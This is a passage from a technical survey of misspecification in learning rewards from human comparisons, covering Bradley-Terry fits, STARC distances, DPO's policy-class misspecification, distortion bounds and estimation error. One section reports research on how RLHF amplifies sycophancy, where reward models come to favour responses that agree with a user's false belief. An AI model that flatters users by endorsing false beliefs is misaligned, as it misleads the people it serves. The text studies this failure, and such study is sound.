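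In the last case, the error in probabilities is large but harmless. Two responses differ by 1 point in true reward, so the formula predicts that annotators will choose the better one 73% of the time. They actually choose it 88% of the time because they are twice as sensitive to quality as the formula assumes, and the reward model therefore learns a gap of 2 points. If annotators are equally sensitive in every comparison, every gap doubles, and the reward model still ranks all responses and all language models correctly.

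The Bradley-Terry model fits the choices perfectly in all three cases, so every measure of misfit in the previous section is zero. The learned reward is still wrong because the choices depend on the true reward in a different way than the model assumes.

### Rewards that lead to the same decisions

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) look for a distance between rewards that is small if and only if it would be safe to optimise one in place of the other. They study inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations of how someone acts. In this field, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A language model is a policy if one treats prompts as states and responses as actions.

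The ordinary Euclidean distance between two lists of scores doesn't work. If $R$ is a reward, then $R$ and $100R$ are far apart, yet they rank every policy in the same order. The rewards $0.01R$ and $-0.01R$ are close together and rank them in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate therefore start from the changes that leave the order of policies intact:

- Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
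- Potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. Here $\Phi$ is any function of the state, and $\gamma$ is the discount rate, the factor by which the agent devalues each further step. Whatever bonus the agent receives on entering a state, it pays back on leaving.
- Redistribution moves reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same.

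Two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if some combination of these changes turns one into the other. The STARC metrics, which Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2023, use this fact to measure the distance between rewards in three steps.

1. Consider every reward that shaping and redistribution can produce from the given one, and take the one with the smallest Euclidean norm.
2. Divide it by its norm, unless the norm is zero.
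3. Do the same for the other reward, and take half the Euclidean distance between the two results.

The distance runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 if and only if the two rewards order all policies alike, and 1 for a reward and its negative. With a single prompt, shaping can only add a constant to every score and redistribution does nothing, so the calculation becomes

$$c(r) = r - \bar r, \qquad d(r_1, r_2) = \frac{1}{2}\left\| \frac{c(r_1)}{\|c(r_1)\|} - \frac{c(r_2)}{\|c(r_2)\|} \right\|,$$

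where $\bar r$ is the mean score. This equals the sine of half the angle between the two centred lists of scores.

Regret measures the consequence directly. If $J^*(\pi)$ is the average true reward of policy $\pi$, and $\hat\pi$ is the available policy that scores best under the learned reward, then

$$\text{regret} = \max_\pi J^*(\pi) - J^*(\hat\pi).$$

The three cases come out very differently on these measures.

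| Case | Largest error of the formula, given the true reward | Largest error in a learned score gap | STARC distance | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near tie | 1.0 point | 0.04 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Dreadful response | 0.9 points | 2.3 | 0.017 | 0 when picking one response; 0.15 when choosing between the two language models |
| More sensitive annotators | 15.0 points | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

STARC gives the near tie its maximum value because the learned reward gets the difference between the responses completely wrong, and normalising removes the size of that difference, which is too small to matter much. It gives the dreadful response a low value because the learned reward is right about most policies, and the regret of 0.15 is only 2% of the true gap between the best and worst responses.

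A reward model that differs from the true reward only in scale has zero error under STARC, but scale matters in RLHF. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the trained language model close to the one they started from. Doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving this penalty, so the trained model moves further from the starting model.

Regret also has a weakness, because it depends on the policies available and on where the developer uses the reward. Learned rewards are usually meant for use in new environments, and some environments amplify even small disagreements between the learned and true rewards. For this reason, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, instead use the squared Euclidean distance between reward parameters, though they concede that a more robust measure would be an improvement.

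### How wrong a model of people can be

Skalse and Abate define robustness with two behavioural models, functions that turn a reward into behaviour. The learning algorithm assumes $f$, while people actually follow $g$. If the true reward is $R^*$, people produce the behaviour $g(R^*)$, and the algorithm settles on some reward $R_h$ with $f(R_h) = g(R^*)$. The assumed model $f$ is $\epsilon$-robust to $g$ if four conditions hold:

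- Whenever $f(R_1) = g(R_2)$, the rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ are at most $\epsilon$ apart.
- Whenever $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, the rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ are at most $\epsilon$ apart.
- People never behave in a way that is impossible under $f$.
- The two models differ.

The first condition is the main one, since it limits the error in whatever the algorithm learns. The second rules out assumed models that would leave the reward too ambiguous even if they were right. The third, surprisingly, excludes the misfit that the previous section measured. No scores reproduce choices of 80%, 80% and 70% among A, B and C, so a population that chooses this way fails the third condition. Skalse and Abate therefore use "misspecification" to mean a wrong link between reward and behaviour that cannot be detected from the fit.

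For the standard models of noisily optimal behaviour, they prove that $f$ is $\epsilon$-robust to $g$ exactly when people who follow $g$ behave as $f$ would predict if each reward were altered by at most $\epsilon$ in STARC distance. Such a model is therefore robust to deviations from its predictions that are equivalent to a small, consistent change in what people value.

Their other results are more pessimistic. One concerns people whose behaviour is always within some small distance $\delta$ of the model's prediction. If the behavioural model is continuous (a small change in reward makes a small change in behaviour), no positive $\delta$ guarantees a STARC distance below 1. Suppose a reward gives every policy the same value. Adding a very small preference in one direction or the opposite one produces two near ties, which are at STARC distance 1 from each other. A continuous model predicts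 almost the same behaviour for both, so even a very small departure from its prediction can make the algorithm mistake one reward for the other.

If people discount the future at rate $\gamma_2$ and the algorithm assumes a different rate $\gamma_1$, it cannot guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5, however close the two rates are. An algorithm that assumes $\gamma_1$ cannot distinguish rewards that differ by a shaping term $\gamma_1\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. For someone who discounts at $\gamma_2$, only part of that term cancels, leaving $(\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\Phi(s')$, which outweighs the rest of the reward if $\Phi$ is large enough. The same limit applies when the algorithm is slightly wrong about how actions lead to new states. Skalse and Abate call 0.5 "very large" and describe such rewards as nearly orthogonal. This slightly overstates the difference, because by their formula 0.5 corresponds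 to an angle of 60 degrees, and orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart.

Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the reward. But these errors are failures of a guarantee that must cover every possible reward, including rewards that barely distinguish between policies and rewards with enormous shaping terms. They note that restricting the set of rewards might remove some of the failures, provided that the true reward stays in the set. They also report that the standard noisy models are completely robust to errors in the assumed amount of noise. The annotators who were more sensitive than expected are an example of such an error.

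### When a better human model gives a better reward

Hong and colleagues ask whether improving the human model must improve the learned reward. For any dataset of demonstrations with continuous actions, such as the thrust of an engine, they construct a person who is arbitrarily close to the assumed model in every state and whose most likely actions are the ones in the dataset. The squared error in the learned reward parameters still exceeds half the largest value that the parameter set allows. The construction works by adding sharp spikes to the person's action distribution at exactly the actions in the dataset. Because the actions are continuous, these spikes can be narrow enough to barely change the overall distribution. Hong and colleagues regard such a person as unlikely to exist.

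Their positive result needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, the log-probability of each action must curve downwards, by at least some amount $c$, as the reward parameters move in any direction. They explain it with ice cream: if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward of chocolate should never make them prefer vanilla. Under this condition,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\, \mathbb{E}_s\, D\big(\text{true behaviour in } s \,\|\, \text{assumed behaviour in } s\big),$$

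where $\hat\theta$ and $\theta^*$ are the learned and true reward parameters, $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and both behaviours are those for the true reward. Halving the divergence halves the bound on the squared error.

The experiments support the optimistic result. Hong and colleagues simulated several biases in small grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player controls a descending spacecraft. They also derived a bias from real human demonstrations. Small divergences did not lead to large reward errors where the condition was likely to hold. However, they also describe a simple navigation problem that violates the condition.

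Skalse and Abate object that the condition is opaque, that Euclidean distance is the wrong measure, and that Hong and colleagues assume a single best reward when real data usually fit many equally well. The two sets of results are still compatible. Mistaking a tiny preference for its opposite is a tiny error under Euclidean distance but the largest possible error under STARC, and much of the disagreement is over whether that mistake should count. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues that support both sides, since wrong human models led to large errors in the inferred reward and better models reduced them.

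### From demonstrations to comparisons

All these theorems concern demonstrations, but some of the reasoning applies to comparisons. A comparison is like a single decision in which the state is the pair shown and the action is the choice between them. The Bradley-Terry model then has the same form as the noisily optimal policy that inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes.

The argument about small perturbations applies directly to preference models, since the logistic link is continuous and the near tie is itself a comparison. Robustness to the amount of noise also carries over if the noise is the same for every pair. The results on discounting and on the effects of actions have no counterpart when people compare whole responses to a single prompt, because there are no later steps. They might matter for comparisons of partial conversations or sequences of actions. The worst case that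 Hong and colleagues construct depends on continuous actions, so it does not apply to a choice between two options.

Their positive result carries over with a small change. One comparison reveals nothing about responses outside the pair, so it cannot satisfy a condition that requires curvature in every direction. With unlimited data, however, the average training loss is what matters. At the true reward this loss equals the entropy of the choices plus the divergence $D^*$ between people's choices and the formula's predictions. At the learned reward it cannot be lower than the entropy, so the two losses differ by at most $D^*$. If the average loss curves upwards by at least $c$ in every direction that changes a score gap, the difference is also at least $\frac{c}{2}\|\hat r - r^*\|^2$, with both sets of scores centred on zero. Combining the two gives

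$$\|\hat r - r^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c} D^*.$$

The curvature is positive when the comparison graph is connected and the scores are bounded.

With a single pair of responses, the only parameter is the gap between their scores. Suppose the true gap is 2 and people answer at random 10% of the time. They then choose the better response 84.3% of the time instead of 88.1%, which gives $D^* = 0.0064$ nats and a learned gap of 1.68, an error of 0.32. If the developer knows that the gap is between −3 and 3, the bound on the error is 0.53. If the range is −5 to 5, the bound rises to 1.4, because the logistic curve is nearly flat where choices are close to certain.

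The divergence in this bound, $D^*$, uses the true scores, which nobody knows, so it differs from the divergence that training minimises. A developer can estimate the minimised divergence from comparisons, but not $D^*$.

### A correct model of people in a language model that cannot express it

Even if people follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and comparisons are unlimited, the training method can still introduce error. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without first training a separate reward model. It treats $\lambda \log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)\big)$ as the score of response $y$, where $\pi(y)$ and $\pi_0(y)$ are the probabilities of $y$ under the trained and original language models, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original. It then fits these implicit scores with the Bradley-Terry loss.

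A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it cannot produce every combination of implicit scores. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO projects the true reward onto the set of implicit scores the model can produce. The projection is the best fit within that set, so it depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data. The misspecification is in the policy class, the set of language models that training can reach, and not in the model of human preferences.

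Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so the second is the best. The language model has one parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta = 0$, with all three equally likely. Raising the first response's probability relative to the third lowers the second's by the same factor, so the implicit scores always have the form $(\alpha, -\alpha, 0)$ with $\alpha = \lambda\theta$. Adding a constant to the true rewards cannot give them this form.

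If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO has to fit people's preference for the first. It does this by making $\alpha$ positive, which lowers the probability of the best response. The next table compares the outcome of DPO at $\lambda = 1$, under two ways of sampling, to that of RLHF using the true reward on the same one-parameter language model.

| Training | Response 1 (reward 2) | Response 2 (reward 3) | Response 3 (reward 1) | Average true reward |
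|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, pairs sampled equally | 21% | 48% | 31% | 2.17 |
| DPO, 90% of comparisons between 1 and 3, 5% for each other pair | 54% | 16% | 30% | 1.87 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 9% | 67% | 24% | 2.42 |

In the third row, training on unlimited and perfectly clean data makes the language model worse. If the other two pairs are equally common, the reversal occurs when more than about 65% of the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. A separate reward model that can score each response independently would recover the true gaps from any of these datasets.

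The STARC distance measures how far the projection can be from the true reward, which is $(0, 1, -1)$ once centred. This reward is 0.87 from $(1, -1, 0)$ and 0.5 from $(-1, 1, 0)$. Even the closer direction does not match the true reward, because the language model has no parameter for lowering the third response while raising the second.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable score for each response in the training data. A penalty discourages adjustments that would change the policy RLHF aims for. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on other data and tested on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, AuxDPO raised its accuracy by 32% relative to the original model, and DPO raised it by 14%. This result is consistent with their diagnosis but does not establish it, since the extra parameters could help in other ways.

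### A reward that contradicts the average log-odds

In the next example, the misspecification is again in the model of people. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study the tendency of language models to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false, and ask when human comparisons produce a reward that favours agreement. They measure annotator bias as the average log-odds that a response agreeing with the user is preferred to one correcting the user, when both come from the untrained language model. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, this average equals the difference between the mean learned scores of the two groups of responses.

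Their counterexample to the equality has four responses. Responses $a$ and $b$ agree with the user's false belief, and the untrained model produces them 10% and 50% of the time. Responses $c$ and $d$ correct the user and appear 30% and 10% of the time. The fitted model gives the four responses scores of −0.274, 0.024, 0.145 and −0.281, respectively.

| Comparison | True probability | Log-odds | Best-fitting Bradley-Terry model |
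|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ chosen over $b$ | 49.1% | −0.04 | 42.6% |
| $a$ chosen over $c$ | 41.4% | −0.35 | 39.7% |
| $a$ chosen over $d$ | 12.6% | −1.94 | 50.2% |
| $b$ chosen over $c$ | 35.6% | −0.59 | 47.0% |
| $b$ chosen over $d$ | 98.0% | 3.89 | 57.6% |
| $c$ chosen over $d$ | 5.6% | −2.82 | 60.5% |

The average log-odds for agreement is 0.316, which indicates a bias towards agreeing, but the learned scores favour correcting: agreeing responses score 0.066 lower on average than correcting ones. Almost all the positive bias comes from comparisons between $b$ and $d$, where $b$ is chosen 98% of the time. The fitted model cannot reproduce that rate without getting other pairs badly wrong.

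It is debatable whether these annotators are biased towards agreement, because the average log-odds favour agreeing responses but those responses win only 48.4% of the mixed comparisons. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, the learned scores match the average log-odds, even if the win rate favours the other group. Here the model fails, and the learned scores favour the same group as the win rate. The error works against flattery in this example, but would favour it if the labels of the two groups were exchanged.

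Shapira and colleagues also limit how far the two quantities can differ. If all the true and fitted probabilities for mixed pairs lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, and the model's mean error on those pairs is $\varepsilon$, the learned score difference is at least the average log-odds minus $\varepsilon/(\delta(1-\delta))$. With probabilities between 10% and 90% and a mean error of 2 percentage points, the subtracted term is 0.22. The reward is then guaranteed to favour agreement if the average log-odds is above 0.22, which corresponds to a choice probability of 55.5%. In the four-response example, the mean error is 17 points and one probability is 98%, so the subtracted term is 8.8 and the bound is too loose to guarantee that the reward favours agreement.

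The difference in mean scores predicts the effect of optimisation only when optimisation is light. In an idealised form of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{kr}$, where $r$ is the score and $k$ the strength of optimisation, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, and correcting responses score 0 except for one in a hundred that scores 5, so agreement has the higher mean score. At $k = 1$, the average multiplier is 2.72 for agreement and 2.47 for correction, so agreement becomes more common. At $k = 1.2$, the averages are 3.32 and 5.02, so correction becomes more common.

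### When two methods of scoring disagree about the winner

If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, any sound way of estimating its scores gives the same ranking once there is enough data. If the model is wrong, which response ranks first can depend on the estimation method. The Borda score of a response is the share of contests it would win against a randomly chosen rival. In the paper that derived a distance from a Markov chain, Makur and Singh prove that with $n$ responses, a deviation of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ from the Bradley-Terry model is enough to make the Bradley-Terry ranking disagree with the Borda ranking, so the deviation needed shrinks as the number of responses grows.

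This kind of disagreement can occur with only three responses. Suppose people choose A over B 65% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 95% of the time. With one contest per pair, B wins 1.30 contests on average and A wins 1.25, so the Borda ranking puts B first, as does a maximum-likelihood fit when all pairs are sampled equally. But ranking by the Markov chain puts A first, since the chain spends 46% of its time at A and 41% at B. Wins over strong rivals count for more in the chain, which helps A because it usually beats B.

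We can only judge which response is better if we know how much people gain from each, and when there are many different people, we have to compare their average gains.

### Average benefit in a mixed population

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, take the average benefit to users as the standard. Each user in their model has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and chooses between two responses according to a Bradley-Terry model of their own. A number $\beta$ sets how sharply choices respond to utility. At $\beta = 5$, someone who gets 1 from one response and 0 from another chooses the first 99.3% of the time. The training method sees only pooled comparisons. Its distortion is

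$$\max_{\text{populations}} \; \frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility the method achieves}},$$

with unlimited comparisons, so estimation error plays no part. A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always does as well as possible.

Some distortion is unavoidable because the logistic curve flattens strong preferences. Suppose 30% of users get utility 1 from response X and 0 from response Y, while the other 70% get 0 from X and 0.3 from Y. X has the higher average utility, 0.30 against 0.21. At $\beta = 5$, users choose X only 42.6% of the time, because the probability that a minority user chooses X cannot exceed 1, however strong the preference. A method that picks the more frequently chosen response, Y, loses 30% of the possible utility, and the ratio of best to achieved utility is 1.43. With only two responses, the Bradley-Terry model fits the pooled choices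 perfectly, so checking the fit does not reveal the loss.

The bounds compare RLHF and DPO with Nash learning from human feedback, a method that looks for a policy whose responses no other policy beats more than half the time. There are separate bounds for training with and without a limit on how far the model can move from the original.

| Method | No limit on movement | Limited movement |
|---|---|---|
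| RLHF and DPO | At least about $\beta$, at most of order $\beta^2$ | At least exponential in $\beta$; for some ways of sampling pairs, no bound at all |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About $\beta/2$ | About $\beta/2$ |
| Any method, with one comparison per user | At least about $\beta/2$ | At least about $\beta/2$ |

RLHF picks the Borda winner when there is no limit on how far the policy can move from the reference policy. It does worse with a limit because the policy then has to trade some responses off against others, and those trade-offs depend on the sizes of the learned reward gaps as well as their order. At $\beta = 5$, the exact lower bound on the worst-case ratio of possible to achieved average utility is 2.53 for any method with one comparison per user, so in the worst case the average user gets under 40% of the possible utility.

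These figures describe the worst population that Gölz and colleagues can construct, and the results for a typical population may be much better. The figures also rely on comparing utilities between people, and we cannot infer such comparisons from people's choices. The bounds for RLHF also apply to DPO because the analysis assumes that the language model can produce any distribution over responses. In the example from Gopalan and colleagues, the language model can produce only some distributions, and DPO does worse than RLHF even though everyone has the same preferences.

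### Errors that comparisons cannot reveal

Suppose people value response $y$ at $r^*(y)$ but are also swayed by some feature of it, such as length or flattery, which adds a bias $b(y)$ to how good it seems. They choose $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability

$$\sigma\big([r^*(y_1) + b(y_1)] - [r^*(y_2) + b(y_2)]\big).$$

Suppose annotators' choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with scores $r^* + b$, where $r^*$ is the true reward and $b$ is the annotators' bias. A Bradley-Terry reward model can then fit the choice process perfectly, and more data only makes its estimate of $r^* + b$ more precise. For example, suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point more than one that agrees with the user's mistake, but annotators unconsciously give agreement a bonus of 1.5 points. They choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time, and the reward model scores it 0.5 points higher. A developer who picks the highest-scoring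 response then has a regret of 1 point. Unbiased annotators who valued agreement half a point more than correctness would make the same choices, so comparisons alone cannot distinguish the two populations.

Learning the bias together with the reward does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that an algorithm cannot learn both a reward and a model of human behaviour from one dataset of demonstrations using only a preference for simple explanations. The comparison example has the same difficulty, since the data determine only the sum $r^* + b$ and any split fits equally well.

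Detecting a consistent bias takes information from outside the comparisons, such as the known answers to factual questions that Shapira and colleagues used to test public reward models trained on human preferences. They added a user's mistaken belief to each question and generated 64 responses that endorsed it and 64 that corrected it. For roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the reward models gave the endorsing responses a higher average score. Some of this may reflect style, since the two groups were generated with different instructions and the endorsing responses may have sounded more encouraging.

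## How the error of a trained model divides into misspecification, estimation error and noise

When developers test a reward model on new comparisons, they usually report its average log loss. This loss is the exact sum of four parts, which come from variation in people's choices, error in the assumed formula, limited training data, and a training run that may have stopped short of the best fit to those data.

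### An identity for the expected loss

Let $L(r)$ be the expected log loss of the scores $r$ on a new comparison, drawn in the same way as the training data. As the earlier section on distances showed, $L(r)$ is the entropy of the true choices plus the divergence of the model from them. Let $r_{\mathcal F}$ be the best-fitting model in the assumed class $\mathcal F$, $\tilde r$ the member of the class that fits the collected data best, and $\hat r$ the scores that the training run returns. Adding and subtracting $L(r_{\mathcal F})$ and $L(\tilde r)$ gives

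$$\mathbb{E}[L(\hat r)] = \underbrace{H}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{D_{\mathcal F}}_{\text{misspecification}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[L(\tilde r) - L(r_{\mathcal F})]}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[L(\hat r) - L(\tilde r)]}_{\text{optimisation shortfall}}.$$

Here $H$ is the average entropy, $D_{\mathcal F}$ is the average divergence of the best-fitting model from the truth, and the expectations are over the datasets the developers might have collected.

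Collecting more data from the same source does not change $H$ or $D_{\mathcal F}$. The estimation error is never negative, because no member of the class has a lower expected loss than $r_{\mathcal F}$. For a fixed class of moderate size, it shrinks towards zero as the number of comparisons grows.

The shortfall depends mainly on the training procedure. Sun and colleagues include it as a separate term in their theory because it is unrealistic to expect training to find the global minimum of a neural network's loss. They measure it on the training data, where it can't be negative. It can be negative on new comparisons because $\tilde r$ also fits chance patterns in the training set. Stopping early can then lower the loss on new comparisons, as with the InstructGPT reward model that overfitted after one pass through the training data.

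### Splitting misspecification along a chain of classes

An ordinary reward model makes several assumptions, which can be added one at a time. The broadest class contains all preference functions, which may assign any probability to any pair. The second class requires one score per response but allows any increasing link, the third requires a logistic link, and the fourth also requires scores that a given network can compute. Each class contains the next, so the distance from the class to the truth never shrinks as assumptions are added, and each increase is the misspecification due to one assumption.

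The next table does this for the three responses from the earlier example, with true probabilities of 80%, 80% and 70%. In the last row, the network gives A and B the same score because its features do not distinguish them.

| Class | Closest fit (A over B, B over C, A over C) | Misspecification (nats) | Added by this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any preference function | 80%, 80%, 70% | 0 | 0 |
| One score, any increasing link | 76.7%, 76.7%, 76.7% | 0.006 | 0.006 |
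| One score, logistic link | 68.1%, 68.1%, 81.9% | 0.038 | 0.032 |
| Logistic link, network cannot distinguish A from B | 50%, 75%, 75% | 0.069 | 0.031 |

No increasing link can fit these choices exactly, because they violate strong transitivity. But in the second row, a link that rises steeply and levels off near 76.7% removes 84% of the Bradley-Terry model's misfit. This doesn't show that annotators have such a link, because with only three pairs, a free link can fit an inconsistency that has another cause. More responses would constrain the link.

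Some wider models don't fit into this chain. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats the score of a response as a random quantity, and the choice probability as the chance that one response's score exceeds the other's. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case that follows from particular assumptions about the score distributions. If the distributions may differ freely in shape, they can produce cycles, which no model with a single fixed score for each response can do. In a cycle, A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, as happens with some sets of dice.

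### Where each modelling choice adds error

Missing features add to the last step of the chain, as in the table. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies a version of this for agents that cannot see the full state of their environment. People judge what the agent did, but the learner computes its features from an estimated belief about the state. The bound on the reward includes a term for the error in that belief, separate from the finite-sample error. More preference labels do not reduce this term unless they also improve the belief.

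A network that is too small also adds to the last step. A larger one can remove that part, but not the error from the logistic link. *The Deterministic Horizon*, Dongxin Guo's doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, argues that a wide enough reward model absorbs most of the misspecification, so that RLHF loses only an amount of order $\gamma^2$ when the choice probabilities are off by $\gamma$, while DPO loses an amount of order $\gamma$. The argument assumes that the reward class contains a function very close to the true reward. But training finds the scores that best fit the choices under the Bradley-Terry formula, even if another function in the class is closer to the true reward. A wide reward model therefore ends up with the same distorted scores that the thesis derives for DPO. In the thesis's simulations, RLHF with the widest network reached a higher reward than DPO at $\gamma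 = 0.1$ (0.886 against 0.824), probably because of some other feature of the set-up.

The effect of pooling annotators is harder to classify as noise or misspecification. For the earlier pool of annotators who wanted a worked example or courtesy, the best Bradley-Terry fit has a misspecification of only 0.006 nats. A model given each annotator's group would reduce the expected loss by a further 0.097 nats, from 0.455 to 0.358. This second amount counts as noise if the true choice process is defined for the pool, and as misspecification if it is defined for each group. Misspecification can therefore be low for pooled data even when annotators disagree strongly.

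Regularisation changes the point to which training converges. If a developer adds a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of squared scores to the average loss in the three-response example, the gap between neighbouring scores settles at 0.496 instead of 0.756. This adds 0.012 nats to the loss, however many comparisons are collected. The penalty also makes the fit less sensitive to chance results in a small dataset. If the developer weakens the penalty as the dataset grows, the added error disappears.

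### How quickly estimation error falls

*From Approximation to Emergence* points out that training a reward model is logistic regression on differences of rewards. Statistical results on logistic regression therefore apply when the score is linear in its parameters, including when each response has its own free score.

Near the best-fitting model, the expected loss is roughly a quadratic bowl. Let $A$ be its curvature there, and let $G$ be the covariance of the gradient that a single comparison contributes. With $n$ independent comparisons, the fitted parameters scatter around the best fit with covariance $A^{-1}GA^{-1}/n$. Statisticians call this the sandwich formula, because $G$ sits between two copies of $A^{-1}$. Averaging the height of the bowl over this scatter gives

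$$\text{estimation error} \approx \frac{\operatorname{tr}(A^{-1}G)}{2n}.$$

If the model is correct, $A$ and $G$ are equal, the trace is the number of free parameters $d$, and the estimation error is about $d/2n$ nats. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (2024) gives the full limiting distribution. The excess loss multiplied by $2n$ approaches the squared length of a normally distributed vector, whose covariance is the identity matrix if the model is correct. In that case, with two free parameters, about 5% of datasets produce an excess loss of at least three times the average.

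The three-response example has two free parameters, since only score differences matter, so the uncorrected formula gives $1/n$. The correction compares how much people's choices actually vary with how much the fitted model implies. Choices between A and B have a variance of 0.160, against 0.217 under the model, and the same is true of B and C. Choices between A and C vary more than the model implies, with 0.210 against 0.148. If each pair receives the same fixed number of comparisons, the trace is 1.87 instead of 2 and the estimation error is $0.93/n$. (If the pairs are drawn at random, the trace is 2.01, because the number of times each pair comes up also varies.)

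The estimation error, $0.93/n$, equals the misspecification of 0.038 nats when $n \approx 25$, or about eight comparisons per pair. At that point the expected loss is about 0.61 nats, of which 0.54 is noise and the rest is split equally between misspecification and estimation error. At 100 comparisons per pair, the estimation error has fallen to 0.003 and the misspecification is still 0.038.

These figures come from a large-sample formula, so they are rough at eight comparisons per pair. In nearly 2% of such datasets, A wins all 16 of its comparisons or C loses all 16. Maximum likelihood then drives A's score to infinity or C's to minus infinity, and a single later comparison with the opposite result would have infinite loss. The 2024 paper on logistic regression shows that reliable performance needs a sample of at least order $Bd$, where $B$ measures how strongly the features determine the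 choice. This holds even for a correct model, and the paper constructs misspecified cases that require a larger sample and have a larger excess loss.

In the example the correction is small because the differences in variance nearly cancel, but it can be much larger. If a model predicts 99.9% for a pair where the true probability is 99%, the variance of the choices is about ten times what the model implies. Correlated judgements, such as the 36 pairs from one labeler's ranking of nine responses, also increase the correction. The gradients from the whole ranking have to be summed before computing $G$, because treating the pairs as independent would understate the estimation error.

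### When a larger class predicts better

A larger class reduces misspecification but has more parameters to estimate. The next table gives the sum of the two errors for three of the classes in the chain, using the corrected formula.

| Class | Free parameters | 5 comparisons per pair | 20 per pair | 100 per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any preference function | 3 | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| One score, logistic link | 2 | 0.100 | 0.053 | 0.041 |
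| Logistic link, A and B share a score | 1 | 0.102 | 0.077 | 0.070 |

All three classes happen to predict about equally well at five comparisons per pair. Under the formula, the smallest class predicts best when there are fewer comparisons, even though it models A and B as equally good when people prefer A four times out of five. The unrestricted class predicts best when there are more than five.

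This balance changes as the number of responses grows, because $K$ responses have $K-1$ free scores but $K(K-1)/2$ free probabilities. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model has the same misspecification, 0.038 nats, on a set of 100 responses. By the uncorrected formula, its estimation error falls to this level after about 1,300 comparisons, when each response has appeared in 26 of them. A model with a free probability for each of the 4,950 pairs starts to predict better than the Bradley-Terry model after about 64,000 comparisons, or 13 per pair. Between these two points, misspecification is the larger part of the Bradley-Terry model's avoidable error, but replacing it with the free-probability model would still make predictions worse.

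Ellis and Neff (2026), in *Model Complexity and Restrictiveness*, show that in one setting each side of this trade-off determines the other. They define the approximation error of a class as its average distance from randomly chosen target functions. They compare it to Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely a class can match a sequence of coin flips and bounds the difference between a model's performance on a sample and in the population. When the targets are coin flips and distance is one minus correlation, the approximation error on a sample and the Rademacher complexity add up to one.

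With three responses, for instance, there are eight possible patterns of winners. Scores can reproduce six of them. The other two are cyclic, and scores can match only two of their three pairs, a correlation of 1/3. The complexity is therefore 5/6 and the approximation error 1/6, whereas unrestricted preference functions have a complexity of 1 and an approximation error of 0. With ten responses, scores can reproduce only about one pattern in ten million.

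A model class can be far from random targets and still be close to the true choice process, because people's preferences are not coin flips. Ellis and Neff can replace the coin flips with more realistic targets, but the connection to performance on new data then holds only under further conditions.

### Guarantees for general preferences and neural networks

The formula $d/2n$ is useful for a linear score on frozen features. With an embedding of 4,096 numbers, it predicts an estimation error of 0.20 nats from 10,000 comparisons and 0.02 from 100,000. For a network with eight billion free parameters, it would predict 40,000 nats from 100,000 comparisons, although guessing 50% every time gives a loss of only 0.69. The formula does not apply when parameters outnumber comparisons, so theorists use other measures of the size of a model class.

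Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, give a finite-sample bound that covers general preference functions as well as the Bradley-Terry model. In each round, their algorithm draws one response from the current language model and one from the original, collects a judgement, refits the preference function by maximum likelihood and updates the language model to the best policy under the new fit. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the total regret over $T$ rounds is at most of order

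$$e^{\eta}\, d_{\mathcal P}\, \log(N_{\mathcal P}T/\delta).$$

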